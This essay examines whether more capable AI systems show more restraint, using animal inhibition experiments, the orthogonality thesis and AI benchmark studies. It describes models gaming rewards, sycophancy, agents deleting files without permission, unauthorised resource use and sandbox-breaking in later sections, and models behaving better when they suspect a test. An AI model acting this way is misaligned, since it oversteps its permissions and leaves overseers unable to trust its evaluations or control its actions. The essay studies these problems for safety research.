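People easily mistake the logical claim for the statistical one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a poll asking readers what the orthogonality thesis implies. Fourteen of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are tiny, but the name makes the confusion easy, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

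A correlation across species can't weaken the logical claim, because someone might still build a capable system without restraint even if restraint rose with capability in every animal tested. The correlation is direct evidence against statistical independence between restraint and capability, but only among the kinds of things researchers sampled. The 2014 experiment sampled 23 species of mammals and birds, not language models, and its r² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77.

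The animal evidence gives only weak support to the claim that capability causes restraint, because brain size is correlated with body size, diet and many other factors. In AI, safety training could also hide the effect of capability. If greater capability made models less restrained, but companies gave their strongest models the most safety training, capability and restraint might be uncorrelated or even rise together. This is a real possibility because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that current systems become more prone to misalignment as developers train them with more computing power.

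Much of what the animal tests measure is part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it. An animal that goes round to the open end of a tube, instead of hitting the wall, is using suitable means to get what it wants. If more capable animals do this better, that doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what agents want and not how well they pursue it.

### The argument from animals to AI

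Bostrom and his critics don't argue from tests like the cylinder task, so the argument has to be reconstructed. The assumption behind it is common enough. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken belief that better performance in AI would bring greater safety with it. An argument for that belief from the animal experiments would go like this:

1. Species with larger brains do better on tests of inhibition.
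2. Species with larger brains are more capable.
3. So more capable animals show more restraint.
4. Capability and restraint go together in AI systems as they do in animals.
5. So more capable AI systems will show more restraint, and will keep better to the limits that people set.

The experiments support the link between brain size and inhibition fairly well among primates and less well in other animals. Brain size is a poor measure of capability, but a defender of the argument could use g instead. This score, based on field reports of clever behaviour in primates, was also related to inhibition.

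The more serious fault is that "restraint" changes meaning in the conclusion. An animal that goes round the tube gets the food, so it gives up nothing by holding back. Keeping to a limit set by someone else may mean losing the food. Success on the tube task therefore shows that an animal can control itself for its own benefit, but doesn't show that it would do so at its own expense.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar fault in the usual argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In their view, the argument uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability like ours, only greater, when it predicts that such AI would escape human control, but a narrower skill at achieving whatever goal a system already has when it claims that intelligence can go with any goal. If they are right, the two claims can't be combined without further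 argument, and the same is true of the two kinds of restraint.

In the 2014 data, primates that did well on the inhibition tests also tended to have more reports of deception, one of the field measures behind g. This is unsurprising, since an animal that wants to mislead a rival about hidden food has to stop itself from going straight to it. The finding suggests that good inhibition can help an agent get round others' limits as well as respect them, though extending this to AI is an inference that the 2014 paper doesn't make.

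Some AI researchers connect inhibition with obeying rules. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI agent should consult a set of rules before every consequential action, then go ahead, correct itself or refer the decision to a person. They compare this check to human inhibitory control, which they define as suppressing an impulse in favour of a response consistent with a rule. That definition includes following rules, which the animal tests don't measure.

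Bandara and colleagues also cite studies of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex who could state a rule but failed to apply it. These cases suggest that people need some control to follow even a rule they accept, but not that control makes them accept it.

### A toy calculation

Suppose an agent has a habit and a plan. On each occasion, it overrides the habit with probability s and follows the plan. Otherwise it acts out of habit. Let p be the probability that the plan breaks a rule, and h the probability that the habit does. The share of occasions on which the agent breaks the rule is then:

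V = sp + (1 − s)h

A higher s means better inhibitory control. If following the plan always breaks the rule and following the habit never does, the violation rate V equals s, so raising s from 0.5 to 0.99 raises violations from 50% to 99%. If following the habit always breaks the rule and following the plan never does, V equals 1 − s, and the same increase in s cuts violations from 50% to 1%.

Both cases are easy to imagine in AI. A coding agent might have a habit of asking before it deletes files, but plan to finish sooner by not asking. Better control would make it delete more files without permission. Another agent might tend to copy passwords into its code because many programs in its training data do, but plan to follow a company rule against it. Better control would make this agent safer by helping it follow the rule.

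Most agents would fall in between. If the plan breaks the rule 10% of the time and the habit 30%, raising s from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts violations from 20% to about 10%. But a more capable agent may also make different plans, because it can find ways around a rule that a weaker agent would miss. If p rises from 10% to 40% as s improves, violations double to about 40%, even though the agent is much better at controlling itself. The formula also weights planned and impulsive violations equally, but a planned one may do more harm because the agent can prepare for it and hide it.

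At best, the cylinder task measures s. It can't measure p, because neither hitting the tube nor going round it breaks a rule. To learn about p, researchers would have to test whether an agent follows a rule when doing so means losing part of the reward. They could compare this with a version of the task in which the rule and the agent's goal favour the same action. An agent that obeys only when it loses nothing by doing so probably has enough control to obey but lacks a reason to.

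Comparative psychology may be more useful to AI researchers for its methods than for its results. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls for a comparative science of AI that borrows methods from animal research and checks whether each experiment has ruled out other explanations. Such checks matter because many animals, for example, may have failed the A-not-B task because they lost track of the food rather than because they lacked restraint.

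### Why exceptions do not prove independence

The exceptions to the brain-size trend don't show that capability and restraint are unrelated, either. Crows have small brains but did very well on the cylinder task. They are also capable animals, so their good inhibition is what one would expect if capability and restraint go together. They are an exception only if we measure capability by brain size. Elephants have large brains but did badly on the A-not-B task, though they may not have followed the experimenter's hand.

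A poor measure of capability will produce exceptions even if the underlying relationship is strong. Suppose that capability correlates at 0.6 with restraint and at 0.7 with brain size, and that brain size has no other connection with restraint. Brain size and restraint will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in which the species with the larger brain shows less restraint is:

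1/2 − arcsin(0.42)/π

With the angle in radians, this comes to about 36%, so more than a third of comparisons between two species would look like exceptions even though capability and restraint were fairly closely related.

Parrots are clever but did badly on the cylinder task, which makes them a harder case for the idea that capability brings restraint. They are not a clear counterexample, though, because African greys were among the worst on that task but the most patient of the parrots in the waiting experiment.

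One capable but unrestrained agent is enough to establish the logical claim, because it proves that the combination is possible. Plenty of clever people are reckless, so the claim doesn't depend on animal evidence.

### Ancestry, selection and training

All the animals in these studies share ancestors and evolved on the same planet. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that intelligence that arose by some other process might therefore come with quite different motives. It adds that it might also be impossible, or very difficult, to produce intelligence without copying much of what evolution did, in which case similar motives might come with it.

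AI models are also related to one another. Companies train on much of the same text and often build a new model from an older one, so twenty models from three companies may provide little more than three independent cases. Phylogenetic regression couldn't easily correct for this, because it needs a family tree whose branches stay separate once they split, and AI developers share improvements across lineages. Boudry and Friederich describe this sharing in *The Selfish Machine?* to show that AI development differs from typical natural selection. The statistical consequence is an inference from their point.

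*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives an evolutionary reason to expect capability and values to go together. An animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, so an internal check rejects the berry instead of natural selection eliminating the animal. Evolution added more of these checks over time. Perception and reasoning evolved alongside them because they also helped animals survive, so what an animal learns depends on what matters to it.

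If Heylighen is right, we should expect animals to have evolved inhibition where it helped them survive and breed. AI training favours whatever developers reward. If they reward only finished tasks, they will tend to get systems that control themselves in order to finish tasks. To get systems that respect limits, they would also have to reward that. The animal correlation reflects what natural selection favoured, and developers may not reward the same things.

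Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that market competition will make AI systems selfish by acting on them as natural selection acts on animals. Boudry and Friederich reply that domestication is a better comparison, because people decide which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the summary of a talk on the same argument, gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

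If breeding for obedience worked by improving inhibition in general, dogs should clearly outperform wolves on inhibition tests. The comparisons so far are small and their results are mixed, which suggests that breeders changed how dogs behave towards people without making them much better at stopping themselves. Extending this to AI is an inference, but developers might likewise be able to make AI systems more obedient without making them more capable, or the other way round.

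### Holding back under threat

A low-ranking animal that leaves food to a dominant one may only be avoiding a bite. Suppose that the food is worth g to the animal, that a bite would cost it c, and that it expects to get caught with probability q. An animal that weighs these up will hold back when:

qc > g

If the food is worth 1 and the harm from a bite is 10, a 30% chance of getting caught deters the animal, because the expected harm is 3. If the animal becomes clever enough to cut the risk to 5%, the expected harm falls to 0.5 and it takes the food. Its inhibition and goals have not changed. Spider monkeys match this example to some extent, since they were better than two other monkey species at taking the food once a dominant animal had gone.

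*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) compares trained dogs with language models. Reinforcement has made both eager to please. A dog can learn not to take food from the table, but its obedience tends to lapse when the temptation grows or nobody will punish it. Its guilty look is poor evidence that it knows it has done wrong, since dogs also look guilty when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding.

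He proposes to measure commitment to a rule by the pressures under which an agent gives it up. Agent A is more committed than agent B if every pressure that would make A break the rule would also make B break it, and some pressures would make only B break it. On this view, some language models already have limited commitments. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 held to the right answer.

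The test exposes restraint that depends on supervision well, but it works less well on an agent that is waiting for the right moment to drop its restraint. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that an agent that recycles only to win people's trust, as part of a plan to deceive them, still has a limited commitment to recycling. Such an agent might pass every test until its plan no longer required it to recycle. A more capable agent would probably be better at keeping up the deception.

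Greater capability could also give an agent reasons to respect limits. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. This would be more than obedience under threat, since the agent would still keep its word after the deal was done. But it depends on others being able to inspect the agent's goals, and the agent has little reason to change them if it can pretend it has.

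Bostrom also argues that an agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it succeed. If so, a more capable agent should see more clearly what it could gain by breaking a limit on its power. The strength of this tendency is still disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds no satisfactory general formalisation of the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that the idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

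### Arguments that intelligence constrains goals

Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent agent would develop better goals. Müller and Cannon point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that this was pointless. An AI that surpassed people in almost every kind of thinking should be able to do the same, so they accept the orthogonality thesis only for the narrower skill of achieving given goals.

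In Peter Railton's version, which Dung describes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign of this. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. An immoral superintelligence could still be logically possible, but there would be less reason to think that intelligence and morality are statistically or causally independent. Those kinds of independence matter more for predicting what AI systems will do.

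In a summary of his article, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many leading scientists of the time were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, so their opposition doesn't show that intelligence made them more moral.

Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and still want only to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no reason to change it, since changing it would probably mean fewer paperclips.

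People do change their goals, though. Dung's first answer is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But if so, most of the aims people care about, including moral aims, are not final goals, and an AI might be able to revise similar aims of its own. His second, stronger answer is that something other than reasoning, such as the reward in training, may fix an AI system's goals even if human goals develop differently.

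Dung attributes a different argument to Olle Häggström. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If so, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

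Dung answers that the link between moral judgement and motivation is a matter of definition. Philosophers who accept it would say that a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone had never made a sincere moral judgement, but this would not make its victims any safer. The reply works well against the strong version of the link. Weaker versions don't help Häggström's argument, because they allow other motives to outweigh moral judgement.

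Heylighen's argument applies to language models in particular. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers, too many to evaluate one by one, so a model has to go straight to the plausible ones. It learns what is plausible from text by people who mostly share ordinary moral values. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would not produce a plan that uses human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a likely continuation. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values are not separate in language models.

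He is probably right that a model trained on human writing starts out with many human values. But a method for picking out relevant options can work without any ethics. A chess program ignores most possible moves, and its only criterion is winning. Turning people into paperclips is a bizarre idea, but cheating, lying and cutting corners are common in human writing. A model could well include them among its options, especially after further training that rewards it for finishing tasks.

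Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis means showing that some abilities require particular goals. He thinks reinforcement learning suggests they don't, because developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. For example, systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. He notes that people and animals may exploit rewards in similar ways, which would suggest that their intelligence and goals are partly separate too.

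He leaves open whether the same holds for systems that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Perhaps a system can't become good at working with people without acquiring some of their concerns. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model to the same level of ability, rewarding only one for respecting limits, and comparing how they act when a limit conflicts with their goal.

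## Measurements of restraint in AI systems of differing capability

Researchers have mostly compared existing AI models, which differ in size, age and training all at once. Some of their tests resemble the cylinder task, because the system must suppress a tempting response that would make it fail its own task. Others test whether the system holds back for a user's sake or because someone has set a limit.

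### Detours in a virtual arena

The Animal-AI Environment has the closest copies of the animal tests. It is a simulated arena where researchers give software agents tasks from animal psychology. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a standard set of 300 tasks with three variants each. Some are detour tasks. In the version used in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021), the agent starts in one part of an X-shaped maze and its goal is in another. Longer arms mean a longer trip away from the goal.

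In a 2019 competition, the best entry solved only 12 of 36 detour tasks, and the top ten averaged about four (12%). These agents were primitive by today's standards, and many may simply have been bad at finding their way. An agent also has no impulse to resist unless its training has given it one, for instance by rewarding it for heading straight to visible food.

The environment offers a check that animal researchers lack. It includes agents that act at random, to measure chance performance, and agents that follow hand-written rules. If a rule such as "follow the wall" solved a detour task, passing it would be poor evidence of inhibition.

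### Stroop and go/no-go tests

In the Stroop test, a person sees a colour word in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue, and has to name the ink. Reading is such a strong habit that the word gets in the way. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, adapted this and 12 other psychological tests to text and gave them to 54 language models that anyone can download. The models had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which are a rough measure of its size. The table gives the results most relevant to inhibition, with human figures from earlier studies:

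| Measure | People (%) | All 54 models (%) | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: extra errors when neighbouring symbols conflict with the central one | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go: responses to the no-go signal | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
| 2-back: wrongly reporting that a letter matches the one two places earlier | 7.1 | 32.8 | 42.2 |

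The largest models did much better than average on the Stroop test and made no go/no-go errors. They did no better than average on the flanker test and slightly worse on 2-back, which mainly tests memory. Even the Stroop result is uncertain, because Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across all the models after allowing for many of them belonging to the same family.

The perfect go/no-go score is also limited evidence of restraint. People make mistakes on this test because they respond quickly, but the text version has no time limit and keeps the recent trials in view. A large model may have had no tendency to respond to the no-go signal, and the same doubt applies to great apes' near-perfect cylinder scores.

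Other tests of conflict also give mixed results. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a flanker test in which the letters X and C were assigned to one key and B and V to another. Every model was nearly perfect when the surrounding letters had the same key as the central one, but scored about 40% to 60% when they didn't. Guessing would score 50%, and always following the surrounding letters would score close to zero, so the surrounding letters distracted these models but did not completely determine their answers.

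In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), models had to use familiar words with new meanings, such as swapped opposites. The old meanings interfered in all 11 versions tested. Interference did not simply fall as model size increased. The least affected model had 9 billion parameters and the most affected had 7 billion, even though the sample included models with only 1 or 2 billion.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave six models a Stroop test with real images. Conflicting words made most of them much less accurate, and the paper credits larger scale and instruction tuning (training to follow requests) with reducing the problem. But its main example, a version of Qwen2-VL, has both, so that example can't show which one helped. The question "What color is the word in this image?" was also ambiguous, because a model could reasonably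 name the colour that the word spells.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether the tests measure a common ability. One component accounted for 39% of the variation across all 13 tests and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. This component resembles the general factor found in primates, though 39% is much lower than the 78% in the 2014 data.

There was no sign of a separate factor for inhibition. Stroop, flanker and go/no-go belonged to one of five groups of tests on which psychologists would expect scores to correlate. A model's scores on the other tests in a group did not reliably help predict its score on a given test, and about 15% of random groupings predicted scores at least as well. Unreliable scores could explain a result like this in animals, but that explanation is much weaker here because the models' scores on these three tests had a reliability of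 at least 0.97.

None of these studies establishes what happens in the most capable systems. Hou and colleagues did not test closed commercial models, and parameter count is an imperfect measure of capability, much as brain size is. Among the models they tested, larger ones handled some kinds of interference better, but not others.

### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, come closer to measuring whether a model respects limits than tests of inhibition do, though many measure something else.

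In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply follow general capability. They took 26 chat models and standardised their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score, just as the 2014 team calculated g for primates. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the scores on each safety benchmark, set so that higher scores meant safer behaviour.

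More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, with a correlation of 0.82 between score and capability. But they behaved worse on two other tests. The correlation was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records how much harm an agent does and how much power it seeks, and −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer.

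This fits Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it. Ren and colleagues draw a similar line between knowledge and propensities, but warn that researchers should measure each benchmark's correlation with general capability instead of guessing it from the benchmark's subject. The MACHIAVELLI result should also be read cautiously because the models' scores differed little, and a rank correlation can be strong even when the best and worst models behave almost alike.

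The sycophancy result is more informative because it also appeared in base models (correlation −0.66), which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chat assistants. Differences in chat training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Models that are better at predicting human text may pick up more readily on what a user wants to hear. But the models also differed in their data and design, and several came from the same families, so the correlation doesn't prove that capability causes sycophancy.

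These models date from 2024 or earlier. The correlations show that safety scores can rise or fall with capability, but they are weak evidence about current models, which were trained differently.

### Holding back advice

A more recent study, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined a milder kind of restraint. Chatbots tend to offer solutions, even when someone who has lost a parent, for example, may want a listener. The study measured how well 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, resisted this tendency.

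Each model had a three-turn conversation with another AI system playing a person in distress. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the conversation on nine qualities, giving each a whole-number score from 1 to 10 and a supporting quotation. One quality was advice restraint, which means not rushing to advise a user who wants to be heard. The judge scored each conversation twice, and models from five families judged a sample of 297.

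The leading models averaged 8.28 for advice restraint, their lowest score on any of the nine qualities, and 9.60 on a measure of safety. Companies train their models heavily on safety and refusals, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the companies have neglected advice restraint.

To separate the effect of size from that of newer training, Huang and colleagues compared 15 Qwen models from four generations, the largest about 100 times the size of the smallest. Scores correlated more strongly with generation (0.80) than with parameter count (0.57). Among models of about 30 billion parameters, scores rose by about three points from the oldest generation to the newest. They conclude that developers can't produce this kind of restraint by making models larger.

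The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The paper gives these correlations for the quality of emotional support, not for restraint in giving advice alone. A correlation of 0.57 is also far from zero. With 15 models, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.8, which overlaps with the range for generation. In a separate comparison of models that use only some of their parameters for each word, total parameter count correlated with scores at 0.83.

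More importantly, newer models are usually more capable than older ones of the same size. They may have been trained on better data or with more computing power, as well as trained more to be supportive. The generation effect could therefore be partly an effect of capability. Even if parameter count didn't predict restraint, capability still might, because size is an imperfect guide to capability, as it is in ravens, which are intelligent despite their small brains.

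One change between generations is easier to interpret. From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. This was by far the largest fall between successive models. (The paper also states that 25 of 26 such changes were within one point, which conflicts with the six gains of more than two points that it reports elsewhere.)

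Huang and colleagues then told GPT-5 to listen and acknowledge the user's feelings, and to give advice only if asked. Its score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. The gains were 1.67 and 1.50 points when scored by two judges from other companies, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the improvement was clear in both sets of scores. GPT-5 was evidently able to withhold advice but usually didn't without the instruction.

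A single instruction changed GPT-5's restraint without changing the model, which is good evidence that a capable system's restraint can vary while its capability stays the same. But with the instruction, the test partly measured how well GPT-5 followed instructions.

The same study shows how comparisons between models can mislead. Three models trained to reason at length scored about two points or more below similar chat models, which suggested that reasoning made models more eager to give advice. The researchers then tested 11 models with reasoning on and off. None became significantly less restrained with reasoning on, and the average change was a gain of 0.17, well within chance. The original gap must have come from other differences between the models.

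The judges are the study's main weakness. When four AI judges scored real conversations between people, they agreed closely with one another, but their scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings. Agreement was 0.15 on a stricter statistic that allows for tied ratings. Huang and colleagues argue, correctly, that people also disagree about such conversations, but AI judges could agree because they share the same mistaken idea of good support. It is also debatable whether users in these conversations had set a limit. Most had only hinted that they wanted to be heard, so a model could fail by misreading the hint.

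### Lapses and consistent errors

A model that breaks a rule now and then may have a different problem from one that breaks it whenever it gets the chance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate inconsistent errors from consistent ones. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

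Suppose two models each break a rule in 40% of all runs. The first breaks it every time in 40% of scenarios and never in the others, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 40% chance of breaking it in every scenario. Its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.6. Their violation rates are the same, although the first looks more like an agent with a plan and the second more like one that has lapses. Bias doesn't always indicate a plan, however, because an impulse that is never inhibited, as in a tortoise that always pushes against the clear wall, would also count as bias.

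Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how difficult the questions were. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On the easy ones, the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest ones, they tended to become less consistent because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy.

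One drawback of the measure is that, on a single programming test, it rises as a model improves. If a model passes the test with probability q, its error is 1 − q and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is q. A model whose pass rate rises from 20% to 80% therefore becomes four times as "incoherent" while failing far less often. This effect can't explain all the results. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same programming tasks, the scores were similar but the errors in the long attempts were less consistent.

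The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of the wrong goal. Their evidence applies mainly to tasks where training aimed at roughly the right target. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models could pursue it more consistently. The findings on model size also come from questions with correct answers and a synthetic mathematical task, neither of which tests whether a model keeps to a limit.

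Averaging several answers reduced inconsistency, as expected, because variance falls in proportion to the number of independent answers. Averaging is a practical way to catch lapses in a quiz, but it can't undo an action such as deleting a file, even if the agent left the file alone in nine other attempts.

### Successive models from one company

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far and much more capable than any earlier one, but noted that the model's skills also made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in its alignment tests.

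A model can behave better than its predecessor and still pose more risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. Anthropic still rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though very low.

Later in the year, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 made unauthorised use of resources in 39% of scenarios in Anthropic's tests, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

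Mythos 5.2 was also more capable than its predecessors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier release, on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. A graph of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would show restraint rising with capability.

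But Anthropic could have changed the safety training between the two releases as well as the model's abilities. Greater capability alone might have cut the violation rate from 39% to 10%, with new safety training causing the rest of the fall. Or greater capability alone might have raised the rate to 60%, with the training more than offsetting the increase. The tests would show the same fall from 39% to 3.1% in either case. To tell these cases apart, developers would need to test a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the same safety training.

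Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, yet the two had almost the same rate of unauthorised resource use. So the models differed in at least one important skill but hardly at all in restraint. However, both rates of unauthorised use are near zero, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, and the models' safety training may also have differed.

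These rates are harder to interpret when models recognise tests. Remarks about possibly being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Counting such remarks may also miss cases, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without mentioning it.

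Suppose a model never breaks a limit when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share t of scenarios and breaks the limit at rate u in the rest, the measured rate V is:

V = (1 − t)u

A measured rate of 3.1% could then mean a true rate of 3.1% in a model that never suspects a test, or 31% in a model that suspects one 90% of the time. In principle, an increase in suspicion could account for the whole improvement. If the true rate u stayed at 50%, the measured rate would fall from 39% to 3.1% as the rate of suspicion t rose from 22% to about 94%.

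These values of t and u are invented, and the published figures don't show that suspicion had such a large effect. Suspicion could even raise the violation rate, if a model that thinks a scenario is artificial takes more liberties because nothing real is at stake. Researchers can investigate this by varying how realistic a scenario is and checking whether the violation rate changes. They would need to repeat the check for each new model, because a more capable one may notice signs of a test that its predecessor missed.
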